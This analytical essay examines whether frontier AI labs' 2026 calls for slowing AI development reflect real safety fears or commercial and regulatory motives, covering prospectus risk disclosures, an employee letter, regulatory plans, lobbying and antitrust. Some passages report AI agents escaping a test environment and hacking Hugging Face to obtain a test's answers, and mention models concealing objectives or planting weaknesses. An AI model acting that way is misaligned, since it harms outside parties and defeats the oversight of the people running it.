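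The warnings in the S-1 are harder to interpret. Risk factors take up about 94 of its roughly 300 pages, and Nolan called them "perhaps the wildest set of risk disclosures ever seen" from a company going public. Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It said its models now write much of its code and do a growing share of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work or plant weaknesses in later models. It warned that it might become less able to measure how well its models behave as they get better at hiding their objectives. It also doubted that the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic accident.

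These passages are weak evidence of sincerity, because companies list risks partly to protect themselves. Shareholders can sue if a prospectus leaves out a known danger, and after the June essay Anthropic could not claim it didn't know about this one.

Mowshowitz had the opposite complaint, that the S-1 mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. The two judgements are compatible, since Nolan compared the filing with other companies' prospectuses and Mowshowitz compared it with Anthropic's usual statements. If Mowshowitz is right, the filing counts against the simplest version of the listing motive, that Anthropic talks about catastrophe to sell shares. A company with that motive would have emphasised the danger in the document it wrote for buyers.

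The filing was less reassuring about slowing down. As Mowshowitz read it, the business plan depended on the same process that Anthropic, in its June essay, wanted the option to slow. The two positions are consistent, since Anthropic had never offered to slow down alone, but they confirm that anyone buying the shares was investing in continued acceleration unless the whole industry agreed to slow down.

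Anthropic also treated public conflict as a business risk, so it did not assume that taking a stand on safety would be good for business. It warned that the fight with the Pentagon could do "significant reputational harm" however the courts ruled, and that customers might delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts. It listed Dario Amodei's reputation as another risk.

### Anthropic's reply and its record

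On the day the essay appeared, Clark explained why the company had published it. "We've always found that the best thing to do is to socialize the concept," he told Axios (*Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, 2026), meaning that people should get some sense of what is coming. This defence relies mainly on the company's record, which is why "always" matters. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over whether safety commitments could survive commercial pressure, and they have warned about advanced AI ever since. Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

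That history is good evidence against the claim that Anthropic invented its fears to sell shares, but weak evidence against the milder claim that the company chose a convenient moment to repeat them. A long record of warnings also helps to build a brand, so more examples will not persuade someone who thinks caution has been part of Anthropic's marketing from the start.

Commitments that cost money are better evidence, and Anthropic's record on them is mixed. In 2023 it pledged never to train more capable models unless it could first guarantee adequate safety measures, regardless of what other labs did. It removed that pledge in February 2026, four months before it filed for the listing. Memorandum reports that under the new policy Anthropic would pause only if it led the field and there was a material risk of catastrophe, conditions that independent evaluators considered much harder to meet.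 The June essay also made any slowdown depend on rivals. Anthropic had a respectable reason for the change, since a careful lab that stops alone may lose the lead to a careless one, but that was just as true in 2023, when much less money was at stake.

In the same month it dropped the pledge, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and lost government business as a result. The company was evidently willing to give up revenue for a principle shortly before going public, but that principle concerned how customers may use its models, not how quickly it trains new ones.

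## The July 2026 letter from AI company employees

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter published on 28 July, less than eight weeks after Anthropic's June essay, made a similar request. More than a thousand employees of Anthropic and competing frontier AI companies signed it. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They argued that the world may need a way to gain time, but that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone.

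The signatories asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down, nor did they specify the tools or what should trigger their use. The letter was therefore much milder than the 2023 pause letter. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signatories and said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

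### Who signed

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub user's copy of the signatory list from the day of publication, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62, and the rest came mostly from smaller AI companies. The count had reached 1,324 by 2 August, according to the programmer Simon Willison.

The signatories were a small minority of the companies' staff. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes Andrew Trask's calculation, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Senior people signed at much higher rates. Mowshowitz also noted that xAI was conspicuously missing, although its head, Musk, endorsed Amodei's pacing essay in September.

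"Employees" is a loose description of the signatories, who included Amodei, four of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised the letter, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*. But Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* says Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter, so it is not independent evidence of what those two companies wanted.

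The Meta employees who signed the letter were contradicting their chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, Zuckerberg complained that the rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

### The reasons the signatories gave

Seventy signatories had left public comments by the end of the first day. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared the point at which AI can build better AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Gao wrote that going slower would give people time to make it go well, but that nobody was willing to stop alone.

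Alex Zhao, also at OpenAI, thought American labs could coordinate fairly easily and worried more about an arms race with China. Zhao compared the situation to the Manhattan Project, which went ahead with its test explosion despite a fear that it might ignite the atmosphere. Competing governments might accept similar risks with AI.

Nicholas Joseph leads pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, at Anthropic. He said that in his own work, models do more of the programming and of the design and analysis of experiments every month, and that he did not know where this would stop.

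Other signatories were less alarmed. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google feared that a badly designed attempt at pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a planned attempt would be better than one that governments improvised in a crisis. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his signature "a bit of a conflicted endorsement" from someone firmly opposed to regulatory capture.

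None of the 70 comments cites training costs or customers' slow adoption of AI as a reason. This is weak evidence that such motives were absent, since people who had them would be unlikely to say so publicly. The disagreements are more informative, because company publicists would probably have left out the warnings about regulatory capture and the remark by Swante Scholz of Google, who worried that his own company was making a catastrophe more likely.

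The letter's wording was a compromise. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction, complained that it was "softpedaling" the danger. Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but defended it because it let people sign without agreeing on how large the risk was or whether to slow down now. This helps explain how the organisers got so many signatures, but readers can infer little from a signature alone about how worried the person was.

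### The Hugging Face incident and the timing

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI was giving them. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident".

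The labs had been warning about AI for years, but they became more vocal in the summer of 2026, just as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. Anyone who thinks the labs are sincere has to explain that timing, and the incident, a serious failure at a leading lab, is a good explanation. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said that it had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, Axios reported.

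Training costs and market catch-up don't explain why the letter came in late July nearly as well as regulatory timing does. Training was expensive all year, and customers were no further behind in using what the models could do that week than in June.

But the incident can't explain everything. Anthropic had asked for the option to slow down seven weeks before the disclosure. The letter is about automated research, not security, and does not mention the breach. Only one of the 70 comments does, in which Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, called it a "clear and undeniable warning sign". The organisers also had more than 1,100 signatures on the first day, so they may well have started before the public knew about the Hugging Face incident. The incident probably brought signatures and attention to a letter that would have appeared anyway.

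The regulatory-timing explanation also fits those weeks. Nolan reports that the US government had spent two months restricting new models with few published rules. Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its own. Companies in that position might well prefer an orderly international system to improvised restrictions, and they could also have been frightened by the breach.

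### Employees' shares

Many employees own part of their company, although they do not set its strategy. At Anthropic, new employees start to gain ownership of their shares after six months. The company's valuation rose by about half between May and its November listing, so employees who held shares throughout became considerably richer during half a year of warnings. In July they could not yet sell on a public market, but they had good reason to care about the eventual price.

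Whether a slowdown would raise or lower the value of those shares depends on which explanation is right:

- **Cost explanation:** Lower training bills would raise profits, and probably the share price too.
- **Market catch-up explanation:** Extra sales of existing models would help staff at Anthropic and OpenAI most. Google's position is mixed, because it also rents computing power to Anthropic and could lose some of that business.
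- **Regulatory-timing explanation:** Staff would gain if the letter helped a listing or led to rules that held back smaller competitors.
- **Safety explanation:** The lab would give up some growth to reduce the danger. The shares would probably lose value, and signatories would be acting against their financial interest unless they thought a catastrophe would make the shares worthless anyway.

Skeptics can therefore fairly say that staff at the leading labs have a personal stake, but their financial interests go beyond shares. The race also makes researchers who train large models scarce and valuable. A slowdown might shrink their teams, and Joseph's work would be among the first to slow.

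Ordinary engineers also had little financial reason either to sign or to refuse, because one signature among more than a thousand barely affects a company's value, especially on a letter that doesn't call for an immediate slowdown. The financial motive is more plausible for founders, who own much more and whose names have more influence.

Loyalty may explain who signed better than money does. Anthropic's staff signed at about three times the rate of OpenAI's, and Anthropic's chief executive had signed too. Some may have followed him, though a company that has warned about AI since its founding also tends to attract people who already share that concern. Signing was probably harder at Meta. Nearly a quarter of all signatories withheld their names, including some at Anthropic, so even there some apparently saw a risk in signing publicly.

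### What the people who left gave up

People tend to believe a warning more when the person giving it has made a sacrifice for it. Two of the July signatories, Jacob Coxon and David Robinson, later resigned.

Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September after four months there. He had previously worked at OpenAI, and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he gave them all up, he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026). "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. The amount he lost is not public, and he still holds shares in OpenAI. If warnings of extinction do advertise how powerful AI is, he could still gain a little from them. But he had also accused OpenAI of acting irresponsibly, which someone trying to promote its shares would be unlikely to do.

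He also left the industry, according to the website The State of AI. That probably cost him more than the shares, since a researcher with three years' experience training frontier models could have expected to earn a great deal.

The skeptics mostly attacked his evidence. Fortune (2026) complained that he offered no emails, screenshots or specific examples of leaders ignoring a warning, and that he proposed no legislation. This is a fair objection to treating him as a whistleblower, since he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors and was worried about what the pressure would do later. But it has little bearing on his motive, because someone can give up money over a fear they cannot document.

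The writer Cal Newport pointed out that such claims were not new. He remembered hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain, wrongly, that runaway self-improvement was only months away. Newport was more shocked that people still working at Anthropic agreed with Coxon, including Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%.

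Robinson had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the safety reports for 12 of its launches. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he wrote in The Atlantic on 3 October that AI companies were not "nearly careful enough". He objected mainly to OpenAI's trial-and-error method of releasing systems, looking for problems and then fixing them. He said this "guarantees periodic failures", and he thought those failures were growing as the systems became more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports that he cited the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

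Robinson gave up a senior job, but it is less clear how much stock he lost. Axios presumed that earlier researchers who resigned over safety left after their stock had vested. Robinson says he was among OpenAI's longest-serving employees, so he may have kept most of his. OpenAI had also merged its safety and research teams under one leader, and the head of safety systems, Robinson's group, was leaving, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. A skeptic could attribute his exit partly to office politics, but someone who thinks that safety is losing influence would naturally object to such a merger.

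Bengio, one of the most prominent signatories of the 2023 letter, went further than either of them. In an open letter on 8 October to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work", he called on people who prioritise safety to leave the frontier labs. As an academic, he had no lab job to give up. His nonprofit, LawZero, was preparing to expand, according to Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI*. LawZero could benefit if safety researchers left the labs.

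Bengio's account of his own past is more useful for judging motives. He admits that for years he played down the danger, "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could continue the work he loved (Bengio, 2026). If that is common, people inside the labs who have a stake in the work should tend to underestimate the risk. They could also overestimate it, since people may enjoy believing that their work will decide humanity's future.

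### What staff support can establish

Many people who build AI systems evidently fear them, which makes it hard to believe the simplest form of the corporate explanation, that executives invented or inflated the danger for profit. More than a thousand employees at competing companies would have had to go along with it, including some at Meta, whose chief executive was mocking the idea, and Coxon would have had to give up his shares for a story he knew to be false.

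Executives may share that fear. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on supervising advanced models, as writing that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". But Marks was describing his colleagues' opinions, and executives are also responsible for revenue and fundraising.

A company can also agree with its staff in public and act differently in private. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, made this charge in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), citing OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals in several states for mandatory outside audits. Employees' sincere fears can also give executives a business reason to sound worried, because skilled researchers are scarce and those whose fears were dismissed might move to a competitor or, as Bengio hoped, stop working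 for AI labs altogether.

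## The companies' 2026 proposals for regulation and the question of timing

The July letter left governments to work out how pacing would operate. By then the heads of three frontier labs had published regulatory plans: Amodei on 10 June, Altman on 1 July and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on 14 July. All three wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release and the United States to set the terms, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026). They disagreed mainly about how much power the government should have.

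### The three plans

Amodei modeled his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration. Third parties would test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Anthropic (2026) was more tentative in the detailed framework it published with the essay. It offered lawmakers several ways to stop a dangerous release, including one that would require the agency to go to court, and suggested they might start with something less strict.

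Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, preferred a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that American brokers fund and a federal agency supervises. Labs would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before anyone could deploy them in the US market. The new body could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs.

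Altman proposed a US-led international forum in the Financial Times and cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as one precedent. The forum would set standards, assess risks and give countries and companies that followed the rules access to the technology. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) called enforcement "the open question", because inspectors can examine a nuclear plant but can see little of what happens inside a data centre. OpenAI had also published a plan for federal law in early June.

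| Plan | Who decides | Who pays | Who is exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | A federal agency, drawing on independent evaluators | Government or a pooled industry fund could pay evaluators | Developers below a compute threshold, or with both small AI revenue and small research budgets |
| Hassabis | A standards body under federal oversight, with independent experts and open-source representatives on its board | Mostly the industry | Every model that scores below the frontier on set benchmarks |
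| Altman | A forum of governments, technical experts and others | No funding plan reported | OpenAI's federal plan would spare startups, small developers and researchers far from the frontier |

The regulatory-timing explanation combines three accusations against these plans: that the labs want to prevent harsher law, that they want the rules written while they lead, and that they want to impose costs that smaller and open-weight competitors cannot bear. The first and third fit together less easily than critics tend to assume, because a company trying to escape harsh law wants light rules, which would do little to burden its competitors.

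### Heading off harsher law

The harshest proposal came from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new cabinet-level agency has written safety rules. Companies that broke the ban would face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals up to 20 years in prison. The ban would cover any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. Read literally, that definition might include models the labs already sell.

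Any lab would prefer its own plan to the Sanders-Casar bill, but the labs' plans came too early to be a direct response to it. Sanders and Casar announced the bill on 3 September, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, seven weeks after the last of the three plans. The labs could have anticipated a similar bill, since Sanders had drafted a moratorium on new data centres in March. Even so, it would be odd to offer binding federal rules in June mainly to stop a bill that nobody had written yet.

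The Trump administration was a more immediate threat. In June it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, citing a weakness in the safeguards of one of them, Fable 5. Anthropic disputed how serious the weakness was and argued that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments", according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026). Altman and Hassabis both published their plans after this. Anthropic's framework had already included options to protect companies from such treatment, such as limiting the agency to listed violations, requiring it to hold equally capable models to the same standard, and giving companies a fast appeal to a judge. These terms would benefit a lab commercially whatever it thinks about catastrophe. They would make regulation more predictable, but not necessarily weaker.

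The labs' interests are easiest to see on the question of state law, because a federal statute can override, or pre-empt, state laws. Early in June, two members of the House of Representatives released a draft bill that would pre-empt state AI laws for three years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's plan specified pre-emption "far more fully" than measurement methods, thresholds or testing institutions. This is the kind of plan a company would write if it wanted to replace existing state laws with an unfinished federal one.

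Anthropic took nearly the opposite position. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reported that the company asked Congress not to block state laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal one. The framework adds that any pre-emption should be narrow, and that complying with federal rules should not shield a company from lawsuits under state law. Anthropic would have gained from leaving out both conditions. It also pressed states to go further than the laws they had just passed. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its state government relations, told WIRED that the strongest models now need more than disclosure rules and self-reporting by companies.

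OpenAI then moved towards the same position. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, called for mandatory national rules and promised to support state laws until Congress acted. He endorsed four California bills, including two on independent assessors and auditors, and admitted that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them. He attributed the change to a recent jump in capabilities. The post appeared six days after Sanders and Casar announced their ban, so a skeptic could attribute the change to that announcement instead. The endorsements also required little of OpenAI, because all four bills had already passed the legislature and needed only the governor's signature.

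CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign rules up to June 2026, found that the strictest state bills had failed and that those that became law mostly mirrored what the industry already did. Contrary to the accusation, then, the labs did not need a federal plan to escape harsh state laws. But the finding also helps the critics, because companies give up very little by supporting laws that require their existing practices.

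### Writing the rules while ahead

Hassabis wanted the new body to be running within months, ideally "before year-end", and said his talks with the administration were going well, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Google DeepMind quickly put its preferred design before the government. Three days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on FINRA, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy recount in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

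Under that design, the labs would help write the first tests, and the industry would pay most of the costs. The tests would also define who counts as a "Frontier Lab", a title that Hassabis said would carry "significant prestige". A lab could presumably use the title to win cautious business customers. Altman's forum would help the current leaders in a different way, by rewarding compliant countries with access to frontier technology. That incentive works only if a few companies, most of them American, remain the suppliers.

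Fear of the technology also explains the hurry, and few people outside the labs know how to test these models. Hassabis proposed that the body should eventually create its own secret tests so that labs could not train their models to pass them. A company that wanted permanent control of testing would not propose this, but how long the labs keep that control still depends on how soon the body creates its own tests. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting the companies' offer of common standards while giving governments and civil society a share in writing them. That would reduce the labs' control over the rules, whatever their motives.

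Anthropic's history fits this accusation better than its 2026 plan does. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans and let the state sue them over catastrophic failures. OpenAI opposed the bill, Musk supported it, and Anthropic asked for changes before giving it guarded support. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Amodei now writes that he had "mixed feelings" because rules written before the risks were clear might have created pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. Anthropic has since become one of the two leading labs and wants binding rules. Amodei says the evidence has changed, above all since the company's Mythos model proved so capable at finding security flaws. Because Anthropic's rise and the new evidence came in the same two years, we can't tell from the change of mind alone which of them caused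 it.

### Why an industry might want regulation

TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* quoted the vice-president's surprise in September, but economists have long had an explanation for why companies ask for regulation. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation, which operates mostly for their benefit. A regulator can keep out new competitors or hold back substitute products, which a company cannot lawfully do for itself. Each company stands to gain enough to make lobbying worthwhile, while the cost is spread across millions of customers who each lose too little to organise against it.

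Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) how a company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs, provided that the rule hurts its competitors more. The company gains if its competitors' higher costs push up the market price by more than the rule adds to the company's own cost per sale. A fixed cost has little direct effect on prices because it does not change with the amount sold, but it helps a large company by driving small ones out of the market or discouraging them from entering.

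If testing and paperwork cost every developer $50 million a year, the expense would equal 0.1% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in annual sales and half of revenue for one with $100 million. (The $50 million figure is invented, since nobody knows what the real regimes would cost.) If the small company leaves the market, the large one may pick up its customers. At a profit of 25 cents on each extra dollar of sales, the large company would cover its compliance costs with $200 million in new business, or 0.4% of its current sales.

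An exemption for small developers changes the result. Anthropic's framework would cover only companies that train models using more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The company earning $100 million would pay nothing as long as its research budget stayed below $1 billion, and it would gain a small advantage over the leader. Stigler's theory allows for this, because small firms often have more influence in politics than in the market and can win political concessions.

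The burden then falls on companies just above the line. A company that earns $510 million would pay almost 10% of its revenue, while one that earns $490 million would pay nothing, so growing from $490 million to $510 million would add $20 million in sales and $50 million in costs. Companies of that size may be the most likely to challenge the leaders. Fernandez told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold", but WIRED pointed out that a competitive frontier model now takes billions of dollars of capital, so a handful of promising startups arguably could. They would qualify through their research spending, and revenue is a poor measure of the burden on them. A company with $100 million in sales and a $1 billion research budget would spend 5% as much on compliance as on research, and its investors would be paying for both.

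Hassabis's exemption depends on how well a model performs, so a small company with an excellent model would have to comply in full. This makes the division of costs across the industry more important under his proposal. If each lab paid 0.1% of its revenue, the company with $100 million in revenue would owe $100,000 instead of $50 million, and most of its disadvantage would disappear. Neither Hassabis nor Anthropic says how the companies would share the cost. Asking the leading companies to accept a levy proportional to revenue could be a first test of whether they want to burden their competitors.

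Delay would also cost the leaders heavily, because a 30-day wait before each release would hurt a lab that sells the newest models more than a company that sells cheap access to older technology. On money alone, then, this accusation is fairly weak against Amodei's plan and somewhat stronger against Hassabis's. James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat, expressed the general suspicion to the New York Post: "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors" (quoted in Earle (2026), *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*). That is true of rules that apply to competitors, but the exemptions would leave most competitors out.

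### Open-weight models

Open-weight developers have a better complaint, which goes back to the 2023 arguments over licensing. They are concerned less about the cost of a test than about what happens if they fail it. Under the strongest option in Anthropic's framework, an agency could order a company to restrict access to a model already in use. A company that runs its model on its own servers can do that quickly, but a developer that has published the parameters cannot, because thousands of people may have copies. The assessment would also give credit for "active safeguards", which users who hold the parameters can remove. The same rule could therefore be easy for a closed lab to obey and nearly impossible for an open one, regardless of their size.

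The rule could still be justified. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, there would be reason for more caution before releasing it because nobody could recall the model afterward. A lab could support the rule for either safety or commercial reasons, so its support is little evidence of which motive it has.

Chinese developers publish many of the strongest open-weight models, so this dispute is also about foreign competition. Hassabis would apply the tests to all frontier models, open or closed, from any country. Once mandatory, the tests would bar untested Chinese models from the US market, though it is hard to see how officials would stop people downloading them. Amodei wants democracies to share advanced chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries, and he supports bills in Congress to tighten export controls on China. In its framework, Anthropic also asks developers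 to watch for unauthorised distillation, in which someone trains a cheaper model on the answers of a better one, and to report it to the government and to each other. Each of these measures would slow the companies that put the most pressure on the labs' prices. Amodei's stated reason is military. He thinks a country with powerful AI could overwhelm one without it.

OpenAI took a softer line on open models. Lehane wrote that frontier safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name", and that most open models compete on cost, control and speed of response rather than at the frontier. OpenAI also signed a public letter in support of American open-weight models. These positions are some evidence against the idea that the leading labs had a common plan to regulate open models out of existence.

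### Lobbying and election money

The labs' lobbying spending grew quickly from a low base. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million, a record for both (Axios, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*, 2026). In the second quarter, Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on issues including export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards, which took its spending for the year past its total for all of 2025 (Axios, *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*, 2026). In the third quarter, OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier (the watchdog group POGO, *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*). Meta alone spent $5.9 million (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026).

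These sums are small for companies of this size, and Anthropic's second-quarter lobbying came to less than 0.02% of its revenue. The totals also don't show whether each company lobbied for or against regulation. The election spending contradicts Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety and told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability".

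Much larger sums went into the 2026 midterms through super PACs, committees that may spend without limit on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. OpenAI's president and investors in the company funded Leading the Future, which began in August 2025. Public First, a rival network that says it wants tighter regulation, started some months later to counter it. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of the money was spent on elections. The New York Post put Anthropic's donations at $40 million and described the recipient as a super PAC. The condition may matter less than it seems to, because Anthropic's money for other work frees other donors' money for campaigns.

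The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million on a single candidate, Alex Bores, the New York legislator who has accused OpenAI of fighting mandatory audits. Leading the Future attacked him, groups linked to Anthropic backed him, and he lost. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) says the groups tied to OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz aim to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who promote them.

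This is awkward for OpenAI, which was endorsing state laws while its president funded opposition to their supporters. A president's donations are not company policy, but voters in New York were unlikely to notice the difference. Anthropic was more consistent, since it supported regulation both publicly and with its money. Its spending shows that it meant what it said about wanting rules, but not why it wanted them, because companies that seek regulation for their own benefit, as Stigler described, also pay for it.

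The spending achieved little in any case. Facing public anger over data centres and jobs, the networks put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races, by Sledge's count. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans the networks backed lost in November.

### Competition law and the cartel charge

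The labs want more from the government than rules, because American competition law may forbid them to slow down together. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they usually condemn agreements to limit output without considering any justification. A joint pause is, in form, a promise by competitors not to develop and sell new products.

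Even if a court agreed to weigh safety, it might not accept it as a defence. In a case from the 1970s, an association of engineers argued that competition on price would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition is good for people. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward a pause over catastrophic risks, since these fall mostly on people outside the agreement. But a lab would have to risk years of litigation and triple damages to test that.

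If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, the labs have no agreement and face little legal risk, but some may carry on. A contract between them with triggers, inspections and penalties would make the pause more likely to hold but also much easier to prosecute. Felstead describes a middle course, in which each lab makes a separate contract with the same auditor, as more defensible though still risky.

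Cartels also need inspections. In a cartel, competitors agree to produce less so that each can earn more, but these agreements tend to collapse because members cheat. A joint slowdown could raise the labs' profits, as in the cost explanation, and the inspections that make it safe would also stop any lab from breaking the agreement to win customers. Critics can worry about this without assuming that anyone is lying about the danger, because the agreement would be profitable whether or not the danger is real.

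On 18 September four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down on 12 September, when the other leaders publicly welcomed Amodei's essay, and that this makes a paid subscription worth less. They also cite the July employees' letter as a sign of earlier coordination (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They do not object to a company slowing down on its own. Public statements of approval are weak evidence of an agreement, and the companies had not committed to a common limit, but the suit shows that the legal risk was more than an excuse.

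The companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", or building a barrier against competitors, according to Law360. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse". The Justice Department's acting head of competition enforcement had warned AI companies about unlawful collaboration as early as April (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026).

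The labs reply that they want the government involved. Amodei wrote in September that it would help if officials mediated the talks or at least enabled them. Lehane argued that public rules would reduce the concentration of power, since the labs now largely set their own rules. Existing law also hinders cooperation unrelated to a slowdown. Just Security writes that fear of competition law has deterred labs from responding together to the distillation of their models, and that official advice on whether a plan is legal often takes months.

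Felstead argues that a law ordering every frontier developer to stop at a stated level of danger would largely remove the legal problem, because obeying a statute is not a conspiracy. It would also put the decision in public hands, whereas a broad exemption would let the labs choose when to slow down, by how much and for how long. Felstead supports only a narrow exception, with conditions to prevent ordinary collusion. A lab worried mainly about safety should be content with either the statute or the narrow exception.

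A lab can also avoid the antitrust problem by slowing down alone. According to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026), Altman said in September that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver.

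## OpenAI's turn towards a slower pace and the cost of training

OpenAI slowed part of its training about a month before Altman said the company would not wait for an antitrust waiver. It was losing roughly $10 billion a quarter at the time. If a shortage of money led any leading lab to call for a slowdown, OpenAI would be the most likely one, so it is a good test of the cost explanation.

### The August pause

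OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August 2026 and gave two reasons in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). One was the Hugging Face break-in, and the other was early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. That policy committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), and the company had never before paused development over safety.

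OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release next. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and earns a reward when it succeeds. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold while researchers used smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and the new safeguards. Product work and most research continued. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* described the halted work as "a specific slice of high-risk training and testing".

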